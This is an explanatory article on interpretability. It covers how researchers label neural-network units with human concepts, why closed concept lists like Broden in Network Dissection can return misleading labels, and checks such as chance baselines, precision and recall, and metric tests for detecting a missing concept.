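# When the true explanation lies outside the list of candidate concepts: labelling the parts of a neural network

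## Units, concepts and lists of candidate explanations

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Engineers choose the procedure but not what the network learns from it, and nobody can tell what that is just by reading the weights. Interpretability is the field that studies what networks learn. One of its common tasks is labelling, in which a researcher describes in human terms what one small part of a trained network responds to. For example, the researcher might label one part of an image classifier "dog snout" and another "the colour red".

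In many labelling methods, the researcher draws up a list of human concepts and a program picks the one that best fits a given unit. The program picks a concept from the list even when the right one is not on it.

### Units and their activations

The smallest part of a network that people usually label is the neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it. The result is the neuron's activation, which is high for some inputs and near zero for others. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the broader term "unit" for any part of a network that turns an input into a single number and could have a meaning of its own. A channel in an image network is a unit. It applies the same neuron at every position in the image, producing a map of numbers. Researchers either keep the map to see where in the image the channel responds,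 or reduce it to its average or maximum.

A unit doesn't have to be a single neuron. The activations of all the neurons in a layer form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted mixture of neurons. The point's distance along the direction is a single number, like a neuron's activation, so a direction is a unit too. A latent of a sparse autoencoder is also a unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few items from a large dictionary.

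Oikarinen and colleagues propose a modest standard for explaining a unit. The label should give people a usable approximation of the function from input to activation, so that they can predict which inputs activate the unit strongly and which do not. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets a stricter standard for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must activate together with the concept, and removing or altering the part must also change the role that the concept plays in the model's predictions. Methods that compare activations with concepts test only the first condition, so even a perfect match does not show whether the network uses the concept.

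### Concepts as functions, and the search through a list

Freiesleben counts something as a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this definition, the set of human concepts keeps changing. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had rich ideas about hunting that nobody now understands.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats a concept as a function, so that a program can calculate with it. The function takes an input and returns the probability, between 0 and 1, that the concept applies. Human annotators supply values of 0 or 1, and a model that compares images with text can supply values in between. Some methods evaluate the concept at each pixel, so the function also shows where in an image the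 concept applies.

Researchers use "concept" in different senses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it for any reusable unit of information in a network, whether or not people can describe it. For labelling, it is more practical to limit "concept" to a property that people can recognise. "Feature" can then mean any property that the network uses, recognisable or not. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave a reason to allow for features that people can't recognise. If AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on an important chemical structure, people might well not understand that structure at first.

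With these pieces the multiple-choice method takes a few lines to state. The researcher chooses a probing dataset D, a collection of inputs on which to observe the unit, and a concept list C. The program runs every input through the network and records the activation of the unit f. It looks up the value of every listed concept c on the same inputs, computes a similarity score between the two sets of numbers, and returns the concept with the highest score:

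ĉ = the c in C that maximises sim(f, c; D)

Yan and colleagues show that many methods share this form, from Network Dissection, which introduced the approach for image models in 2017, to much later ones. The methods differ mainly in where they get the concept values and which score they use.

Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example with a probing dataset of six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on the first three because it responds to pets. The program scores each concept by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of images where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33, so the program correctly returns "pet".

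If we remove "pet" from the list, the program returns "dog", with a fairly high score of 0.67. With other scores, the loss doesn't show at all. If the score is the share of activating images that the concept covers, "animal" gets a perfect 1. If it is the share of the concept's images that activate the neuron, "dog" and "cat" each get 1.

Any finite list has a highest-scoring concept, so the method labels every unit, even one that no listed concept comes close to describing, unless the researcher adds a rule for rejecting weak matches. Yan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned concept falls short of the best concept on the list by no more than a certain margin. For several common scores, this margin shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log(|C|/δ)/|D|), where |C| is the number of listed concepts and |D| the number of inputs. The guarantee covers only listed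 concepts, so a larger probing dataset does not help the method find an unlisted one.

A method has a closed vocabulary if the researcher fixes the list before examining the unit, usually because labelling data for more concepts takes a lot of work. Image methods, for example, need someone to mark where each concept appears in every probing image, and few datasets have such markings. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) calls this a closed-world assumption, under which a method can miss concepts that nobody annotated or that annotators marked at a coarser or finer level. A method has an open vocabulary if it can propose any concept that people can put into words. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys methods in which a language model is given the texts that activate a unit most and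 writes a description such as "legal clauses". La Rosa and Gilpin's own method falls between the two. Users may enter any concepts they like and revise them after seeing the results, but each search covers only the concepts they entered.

### Five ways for the true explanation to be missing

"Not on the list" covers several quite different situations.

1. An ordinary concept was left off. A neuron in a chest X-ray model gets the label "lung opacity" although it responds to hospital-specific markings, an example from Yan and colleagues that fits any list made up only of medical findings.
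2. The truth is a combination of listed concepts. In an example from La Rosa and Gilpin, a neuron responds to white cats and to dogs of any colour, which takes a formula: (cat AND white) OR dog.
3. The unit responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.
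4. The property has no word, but people can describe it or learn it. English has no word for the Korean *jeong*, an affection that only develops over time, which Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, nevertheless manage to convey in a sentence. A property of this kind that a model uses is an unnamed feature.
5. People cannot grasp the property at all, even with examples and instruction. A candidate for such an alien feature is whatever a network picks up in adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that throw its output off; Hewitt and colleagues expect these to stay beyond human reasoning.

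It is unsettled whether anything belongs under the last heading. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats it as an open question whether people can understand, even in principle, the non-human concepts that networks learn.

The other cases need different remedies. If the list leaves out the right concept, the labeller needs a longer list, and if the unit responds to a combination of concepts, the labeller needs to search over formulas. If the unit responds to unrelated things, the labeller has to split it and label the pieces. A feature that has no name has to be described, given a new word or taught. No label will work for an alien feature, but Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that researchers could still locate it, measure when it is active and test what happens when they change it.

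A low score alone does not show which remedy to try. In the pets neuron example, when "pet" is missing from the list, "dog" scores highest at 0.67. One labeller adds "pet", which scores 1. Another leaves the list alone and writes "dog OR cat", which also scores 1 on these six images. A third, who sees nothing that dogs and cats have in common, reports that the neuron has two unrelated triggers. For speakers of a language without a word for pets, the neuron responds to an unnamed feature. All four descriptions start from the same score of 0.67. Choosing between "pet" and "dog OR cat" requires a new input, such as a picture of a pet rabbit.

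### Polysemantic units and superposition

A unit that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic. The definition includes "seemingly" because people judge what is related, and they may miss a common feature that the network uses. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test for neurons, in which the activation must be high for two concepts and changing it must affect the model's behaviour with respect to both.

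The best-known explanation for why training produces such units is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Elhage and colleagues explain that a layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network that uses these directions can represent many more features, but the features interfere with one another. For example, suppose five features are represented by arrows in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. When one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along either neighbouring arrow gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, although the neighbour's feature is absent. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from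 most inputs, because two features then seldom occur together and the nonlinear step in each neuron can filter out small false readings. But each neuron now carries a little of many features, so it will look polysemantic to anyone who tries to label it.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who show that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature to have its own. If the hypothesis holds, many neurons are the wrong thing to label, and no concept list, however long, contains a single good answer for them. This is a major reason to label directions and sparse-autoencoder latents instead.

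### Human concepts and machine concepts

In a 2022 conference keynote, Been Kim, an interpretability researcher now at Google DeepMind, presented a diagram that shows where the missing explanations might lie (summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2*, 2022). It has two overlapping circles, which represent roughly what humans know and what a machine knows. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of chess concepts in the self-taught program AlphaZero, calls them H and M. The overlap, M ∩ H, contains what both know, H − M what only humans know, and M − H what only the machine knows. Kim's usual example from M − H is move 37 of the second game that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players still discuss the move, and according to Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, they still do not know how to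 generalise it.

A concept list is a finite sample from H. Concepts missing from the list and combinations the search didn't find lie in the overlap of M and H, so a better list or search could find them. The separate parts of a polysemantic unit may well lie there too. Unnamed features are in M − H only for now, since H grows as people learn. Alien features would be those in M − H that people could not be taught. A closed-vocabulary method can return only members of H, whatever unit it labels. Schut and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have tried to "shoehorn" all of M into the overlap, and Kim says this includes much of her own earlier work.

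The picture is a simplification. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts that seem to sit in the overlap would turn out, on inspection, to differ between people and machines, so a roughly correct label can still mislead. For a neuron that tracks sentiment, they would rather write *sentiment* with a subscript M, as a reminder that the machine's version probably differs from the human one in systematic ways.

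The picture also doesn't show how large M − H is. Pierucci and colleagues argue that most ways of dividing a continuous space of internal states into two groups have no description, because there are uncountably many such divisions but only countably many finite descriptions. They concede that most of these divisions are arbitrary cuts that no network uses. A real network also has a finite number N of states and hence 2^N possible divisions, each of which has a finite description in principle, though it may be unusably long. Researchers still have to measure how many of the features that networks *do* use fall outside H, and the measurements so far are biased because methods that start from human labels mostly find features in the overlap between M and H.

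Hewitt and colleagues consider two reasons to doubt that the gap between human and machine concepts is a lasting problem. The first is that larger models will converge on human concepts by themselves. Hewitt and colleagues argue that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap instead. The second is that existing words, in long enough combinations, can already describe anything a machine represents. They accept that such a description may be possible for any concept, but it could be too long for anyone to use in conversation or build on. If so, the line between an unnamed feature and an alien one depends partly on how long an explanation a person can follow.

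## Matching a unit to the best concept on the list

A person can label a unit by looking at the images that activate it most and writing down what they have in common, but this takes too long for networks with thousands of units. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the job for image networks. The program treats each unit, here a channel, as if it outlined some concept, such as "airplane" or "wood", and checks how well its outlines agree with outlines drawn by people.

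### The Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues took the human outlines from Broden (from "broadly and densely labelled"), a probing dataset they made by merging several existing collections of annotated images. It has about 63,000 images and 1,197 concepts, which are objects, scenes, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most are objects or scenes, and only 32 are materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Textures and scenes are not outlined, so their labels apply to the whole image.

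The merging also removed some possible labels. Bau and colleagues combined synonyms, kept only concepts with at least ten images, and ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". The best available label for a unit that responds only to left legs is therefore "leg".

### From activation map to label

For each unit k, the program goes through five steps.

1. It runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's activation map, which is usually much coarser than the image. In VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, the last maps have 14 × 14 positions for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.
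2. It finds the threshold Tₖ that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. It enlarges each map to the size of the human annotation, filling in the values between grid points smoothly (upsampling). The pixels where the enlarged map reaches Tₖ form the unit's region Mₖ(x) in image x.
4. It compares this region with the annotated region L꜀(x) of every concept c, adding up the areas over the whole dataset before dividing:

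   IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

The sums cover only images with at least one label of the same kind as c, because the collections that make up Broden don't all annotate the same kinds of concept.
5. It labels the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a "detector" for the concept.

To compare whole layers, Bau and colleagues count how many different concepts have at least one detector.

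The threshold in the second step affects which label a unit gets. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the same work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied the threshold for two units, one sensitive to paintings and the other to horses. At looser thresholds, the best match for both was the colour brown. The researchers kept the tight threshold because it brings out specific concepts. The label therefore describes only the unit's strongest half-percent of activations, although later layers receive the weaker ones too.

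### Which units got a good label

The first networks that researchers dissected are small by today's standards. After AlexNet learned to recognise 365 kinds of scene, 81 of the 256 units, or channels, in its last convolutional layer were object detectors, covering 40 different objects. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined VGG-16, which had learned the same task, using a longer list of concepts and a threshold at the top 1%. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. In the 2017 comparison, ResNet had detectors for the most concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

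A label can pass the cut-off and still be wrong, so the 2017 study also had people check the labels. Raters looked at the image patches that most strongly activated each unit of an AlexNet that classifies 205 kinds of scene, and wrote short descriptions of them. A unit counted as interpretable if other raters confirmed its description. For the interpretable units, raters then judged whether the program's label described most of the patches, without knowing whether a label came from a person or the program.

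| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Human labels accepted | Program's labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The second column counts the units that people could describe, regardless of IoU. For a sizeable share of them, the program returned a label that people rejected. In the first layer, the program trailed the human labels by 45 percentage points, which Bau and colleagues attribute to Broden having too few low-level colours and textures. The gap also extends beyond simple patterns in early layers. For texture units in the fifth layer, Zhou and colleagues report that raters accepted 96% of the human labels and 39% of the program's.

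These figures are an early estimate of how often a list of about 1,200 concepts fails on units that people can describe. The estimate is rough because the raters saw only 15 images per unit. Some disagreements are also hard to settle. For one fourth-layer unit, the program chose "chequered" and raters wrote "windows". For another, it chose "crosswalk" and they wrote "horizontal lines".

### A high score for the wrong concept

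Suppose that a unit activates on 100 of 10,000 images, and that all 100 show checkerboard patterns. "Checkerboard" is not on the list, but "floor tile" is. Floor tiles appear in 100 images, 40 of which are among those that activate the unit. Counting images instead of pixels, the IoU is

40 / (100 + 100 − 40) = 40 / 160 = 0.25

This is more than six times the cut-off, so the unit is labelled a floor-tile detector. Yet 60 of the 100 images that activate it contain no floor tiles, and perhaps show chessboards, tablecloths or racing flags, while it stays inactive on 60 images that do contain them. The association is real, since two unrelated sets of this size would share about one image. It exists because many tiled floors have a checkerboard pattern. The label would still pass with only eight shared images, which would give 8/192, or about 0.042, and leave 92 activations unexplained.

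Broden contains the texture "chequered", so the 2017 program could have labelled this unit correctly. The list in the 2020 study is longer, with 1,825 concepts, but it covers objects, parts, materials and colours and has no textures, so it lacks "chequered".

Bau and colleagues warned in 2017 that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example. They add that a unit may respond to something finer than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and then get a low IoU for "chair". In both cases the low score is at least a hint that something is wrong, which the labeller doesn't get with the checkerboard unit because a listed concept overlaps with the missing one.

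Bau and colleagues displayed the two units that best matched each concept in each network, and even some of these have incomplete labels. One GoogLeNet unit activates on both horses and dogs, and another on jets and white ellipsoids. No single concept on the list can cover either pair, though a logical formula that combines concepts might.

### The dispute over the 0.04 cut-off

Freiesleben finds Network Dissection "impressive in its story but not in its details". He objects that Bau and colleagues never explain why they set the IoU cut-off as low as 0.04, and that even their best examples reach only about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the most matched concepts, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off. About three quarters of the concepts match no unit, while up to 37 units share the label "airplane".

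Some of this has an answer. The step that marks the unit's region limits how high the IoU can go. The region covers about 0.5% of all positions, so for a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, a unit that activates nowhere else still can't score above about 0.1. For a concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels, no unit can pass. At the other extreme, a region that has nothing to do with the concept gets an IoU of at most about 0.005, so the cut-off is some eight times what chance would give. (With over a thousand concepts to choose from, the best match will sometimes beat chance by luck, especially among concepts with few images.)

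Outlining objects is also hard. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues took their concept regions from a segmentation model, a network built to outline objects in images, and even this model averages an IoU of only 0.234 on objects. One VGG-16 unit labelled "airplane" had an IoU of 0.09. When they used its peak activation to separate airplane photographs from photographs of other objects in a different collection, it reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. A unit can therefore be a fairly good sign that an airplane is present even if it outlines the airplane badly. They checked only one unit this way, though, so others with similar scores may not do as well.

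Bau and colleagues also tested whether random mixtures of units would match concepts as easily as the units themselves. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, by rotating the space of activations. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it, so the network can compute the same outputs as before. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So the cut-off is not so loose that any direction in this layer would pass it, although some random mixtures still did.

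The result depends on the architecture. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the test with the same cut-off on three newer networks. In a standard ResNet-50, fewer units passed after rotation. In a ResNet-50 without the step that sets negative values to zero at the end of each block, the number stayed the same, and in ConvNeXt, which also lacks this step, it rose. Both of these networks had far fewer matched concepts before rotation. In networks like these, a match is no reason to think that a single channel is better to label than a random direction.

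Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare networks, and they report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so a cut-off of 0.04 does little harm for that purpose. But an IoU above 0.04 is far from enough to show what one particular unit responds to, and Freiesleben's criticism holds there. Oikarinen and colleagues have devised tests for the separate question of whether IoU is the right score to use.

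### Removing the labelled units

Freiesleben also objects that a match doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. Researchers can test this by forcing the unit's output to zero.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed single units from AlexNet. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered the accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered it by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered the accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Freiesleben was not convinced, and puts the typical loss for a class at about 8%. He expects that removing all 37 airplane units from ResNet would barely affect its ability to detect airplanes.

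Later experiments make this expectation less plausible, though none of them tested those 37 units. In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from VGG-16 and measured how well it could still tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Removing the four most important units, labelled snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all classes hardly changed. Removing the other 492 units instead left it at 77.7%. When they removed the 20 most important units for each class in turn, accuracy at recognising that class averaged 53.0%.

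However, Bau and colleagues chose these units by how much damage removing them caused, not by their labels. The experiment shows that the network relies on a few units for each class, but not that the labels are correct. If the "snow" unit responded to any bright slope, removing it would make the network just as much worse at recognizing ski resorts.

In the 2018 study, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which kind of scene would lose the most accuracy if a unit were removed, given only the unit's IoU with every concept. On copies of AlexNet it had not seen, the classifier picked the right class out of 365 for 38.7% of the units. Taken together, a unit's scores therefore carry information about what the unit does, but the usual label keeps only the highest score.

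The strongest evidence comes from networks that generate images. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues took a generator of church scenes, ranked its units by their IoU with "tree", and removed the top 20. The area of trees in the generated images shrank by 53.3%, while buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky. The units were labelled first, and the labels predicted the effects. Freiesleben asks for this kind of test and praises earlier work on generators for using it. Since nearly half of the tree area remained, other units must help to draw trees. The study tested units in groups of 20, so it doesn't confirm the label of any single one.

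### How the probing dataset changes the label

Even if the list stays the same, a unit's label can change with the images. In 2023, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of one scene classifier twice, once with each of two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. For 60 of the neurons, the two labels were very different. Some of the examples they give are these:

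| Neuron | Label and IoU with ADE20k | Label and IoU with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant, 0.082 | potted plant, 0.194 |
| 435 | runway, 0.071 | airplane, 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table, 0.069 | horse, 0.171 |
| 257 | tent, 0.042 | bus, 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table, 0.193 | TV, 0.086 |

All ten labels pass the 0.04 cut-off, so someone with only one of the two datasets would see nothing wrong. They would call neuron 257 a tent detector or a bus detector, depending on which dataset they had.

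Part of the reason may be how the method sets its threshold. The program marks the top 0.5% of a unit's activations as its region, whatever the dataset. If a unit responds to horses and the dataset has hardly any, most of the top 0.5% will be weak responses to other things, and the program will look for a label for those things. The two datasets do differ in content. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

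Alternatively, these neurons may be polysemantic, with each dataset bringing out a different trigger. Ramaswamy and colleagues scored each neuron's label from one dataset on the other, and the IoU was usually below 0.04. This is evidence against the neurons responding strongly to both concepts wherever they appear, but a concept could also score low just because it is rare in that dataset.

The problem affects directions as well as neurons. Ramaswamy and colleagues used each dataset to find the direction in activation space that best separates images that contain a given concept from images that don't. For 32 concepts, the directions from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular.

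They recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data, and they would trust the labels only for similar images. They admit that the shortage of annotated datasets makes this advice hard to follow. They tested Network Dissection on only one network, so the share of unstable labels could differ in other networks.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts are generally harder to learn than the scenes they are used to explain. They trained simple models to predict each Broden concept from the activations of an image network, and compared the results with the scene classifier's. On a precision score that adjusts for how common each item is, the median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the kinds of scene. The five main concepts in one method's explanation of "bathroom" were "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", and all were harder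 to learn than "bathroom". This casts doubt on the assumption that a network first detects objects such as a toilet and a bathtub and then uses them to recognize a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues would therefore use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they explain. This would remove some misleading answers, but a shorter list is also more likely to lack the right concept.

People can also handle only a limited number of concepts in an explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 participants which concepts were present in an image. With 8 concepts to check, participants found 71.7% of those present, and with 32 they found 56.8%. Most preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts. This limit applies to the explanation, so the list that a program searches may still be much longer.

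## Detecting that the right concept is missing

The search finds only the best label among the concepts on the list. Four checks help to show how well that label describes the unit, and each takes more work than the one before. The made-up checkerboard unit serves as a test case. It activates on 100 of 10,000 images, and its label, "floor tile", also applies to 100 images, but only 40 images are in both sets.

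### Comparing the score with chance

The check that takes the least compute is to shuffle the unit's activations among the images, so that they have no relation to any concept, and search the list again. If the score compares regions, the labeller must shuffle whole activation maps. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how high the best score gets by chance.

Suppose the list has 1,825 concepts, as in the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues, and each appears in 100 images. A shuffled unit shares one image with any given concept on average, but its best match usually shares five or six, for an IoU of about 0.03. The best match shares eight images and passes the 0.04 cut-off in about 1% of shuffles, or about 11% if the list is ten times as long. A longer list therefore needs a higher cut-off.

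The floor-tile label, with an IoU of 0.25, passes this check easily. This rules out coincidence, but the label could still be wrong, because tiled floors tend to have checkerboard patterns. Random mixtures of real units, like those Bau and colleagues made by rotating a layer, are a stricter comparison than shuffled units because they still respond to something in the images.

### Precision and recall

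Oikarinen and colleagues treat a label as a prediction of when the unit will activate. Recall is the share of activating inputs that show the concept, and precision is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit. Some researchers instead treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps the definitions of recall and precision. For "floor tile", both are 40/100, or 0.4.

IoU combines the two into one number, 1 / (1/precision + 1/recall − 1), so very different labels can get the same score. Here are three possible labels for the checkerboard unit:

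| Label | Images with the concept | Of these, activating | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chessboard | 25 | 25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| floor tile | 100 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| patterned surface | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

"Chessboard" is correct but too narrow. A polysemantic unit produces similar scores if the label names only one of its triggers. "Patterned surface" is too broad, like the label "bird" for a unit that responds only to flying birds. When precision and recall are both low, as for "floor tile", the label probably only partly overlaps with the true concept, and narrowing or widening it won't help much.

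Precision and recall both depend on the threshold the labeller uses to separate active from inactive. A stricter threshold leaves fewer activating images, so precision stays the same or falls, while recall can rise or fall.

### Looking at the inputs that don't fit

The next check is to look at the 60 images that activate the unit but show no floor tiles. If they contain chessboards, tablecloths and racing flags, their common feature is a checkered pattern. If the 60 tiled floors that leave the unit inactive all have plain or hexagonal tiles, tiling alone does not activate it. Some of the mismatches may only be annotation errors, so it is worth checking whether the annotators overlooked any tiles.

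Many labellers look only at the strongest activations. Suppose the unit's ten strongest images all show tiled floors. A top-ten check then gives "floor tile" a perfect score, although its recall over all 100 activating images is only 0.4. The strongest activations are not a random sample. A tiled floor can fill the whole picture with large, regular squares, so it may well activate the unit more than a distant flag does. If the ten were drawn at random from the 100, all of them would show tiled floors only about once in 20,000 draws.

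A top-ten check also does not measure precision, because the labeller never sees the tiled floors that fail to activate the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues find the same gap in the most common kind of crowdsourced test, in which raters judge whether the label fits a unit's top images.

Relying on a unit's strongest activations would be more reasonable if they accounted for most of what the unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ResNet-50. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how much accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. They then sorted the images by how strongly each activated the channel and added up the sizes of the changes. The table shows the share of a channel's total effect that falls on the images that activate it most strongly, averaged over channels.

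| Strongest images | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 55% | 85% | 77% |

Some labelling methods use only the top 15 images. Each matters almost nine times as much as an average image, but together they account for about a quarter of a percent of the effect.

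To compute these shares, Oikarinen and Weng summed the sizes of the changes whether removing the channel helped or hurt, so thousands of tiny changes add up to a large total. A large share for weak activations therefore doesn't show that they follow any concept people could name, though sometimes they do. For example, channel 136 in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who saw only its top images would label it "snow" and have no reason to suspect that it responds to animals too.

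### Removing a concept known to be right

The last check tests the score itself. The labeller takes units whose concepts are known, removes those concepts from the list and runs the search again. The output units of an image classifier are convenient for this, since the unit for "goldfish" should respond to goldfish. If the replacement labels score about as well as the correct ones did, a high score for an unfamiliar unit is no reason to think that its concept was on the list.

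After the removal, the winner will often be a concept that is a little too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues imitate these two errors without a real list. They start with the correct concept's labels, which mark whether each input has the concept. The missing-labels test deletes about half of the positive labels at random. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many. The score should fall in both tests. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulations.

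Only five of the 18 metrics they tried pass:

- IoU
- F1, which always ranks labels in the same order as IoU
- the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between activations and concept values
- cosine similarity
- the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds

Recall and AUC (a common score for classifiers) fail the extra-labels test. Precision fails the missing-labels test. Plain accuracy, the share of inputs on which label and unit agree, fails both tests, as does a correlation that uses only the rank order of the values.

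Most of these failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit activates on a fraction γ of the inputs and its label is perfect. Doubling the labels by adding wrong ones on another γ of the inputs lowers accuracy from 1 to 1 − γ, a drop of only 0.0001 if the unit activates on one input in 10,000. IoU drops from γ/γ = 1 to γ/(2γ) = 1/2, whatever γ is, because it ignores inputs where the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. Accuracy counts those inputs as successes, and they make up almost all the data for a rare concept.

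The same reasoning gives the change in other scores:

| Score | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −1/2 | 0 |
| Precision | 0 | −1/2 |
| Accuracy | −γ/2 | −γ |
| Balanced accuracy | −1/4 | −γ/(2(1 − γ)) |
| F1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| IoU | −1/2 | −1/2 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on activating inputs and on all other inputs. Every entry containing γ shrinks towards zero as the concept gets rarer. This matters most for sparse-autoencoder latents, which are trained to activate rarely.

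Accuracy can be misleading, as the checkerboard unit shows. The label "floor tile" agrees with the unit on 40 images where both are present and 9,840 where neither is, for an accuracy of 98.8%, but a label that never applies to any image would get 99%.

A good metric can also fail because of how researchers choose the inputs. To save money, some evaluations of language models use a sample in which half the inputs are those that activate the unit most strongly and half are random. Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 of each, and correlation no longer passed the extra-labels test. If a concept applies to one input in 1,000, doubling its labels adds a wrong label to about one more in 1,000. A random sample of 25 inputs has about a 2.5% chance of including any of these wrongly labelled inputs, and in the simulation the score fell in 2.7% of cases.

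Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with broader and narrower concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts from general to specific, because real concepts are not random halves or doubles of one another. For each of the 1,000 output units of an image classifier, they replaced the correct class with the next broader category. IoU fell for 99.8% of units, balanced accuracy for 64.5% and recall for none. They also built 400 units for broader categories and replaced each correct category with its largest subcategory. Correlation fell for all 400 units, IoU for 91.6% and precision for 43.7%.

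But a fall in the score helps only a labeller who has seen the higher score. With an unfamiliar unit, the labeller sees one number and has to decide whether it is too low. Another experiment by Oikarinen and colleagues comes closer to this situation. In ten setups where they knew the correct concepts, they scored every pairing of a unit with a concept and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored higher than the incorrect ones, across all units at once. A single cut-off for all units can work only if the correct pairings consistently score higher. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67.

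Even with correlation, some wrong labels score higher than some right ones. In practice the overlap is probably larger, because most of the incorrect pairings joined a unit with an unrelated concept, whereas a search returns the closest concept it can find. The units also came mostly from output layers, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden units may behave differently.

They recommend correlation overall. Cosine similarity did nearly as well, but its performance collapsed when they added a constant to every activation, which the next layer of a network can cancel out.

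### How current labels do on the whole range of activations

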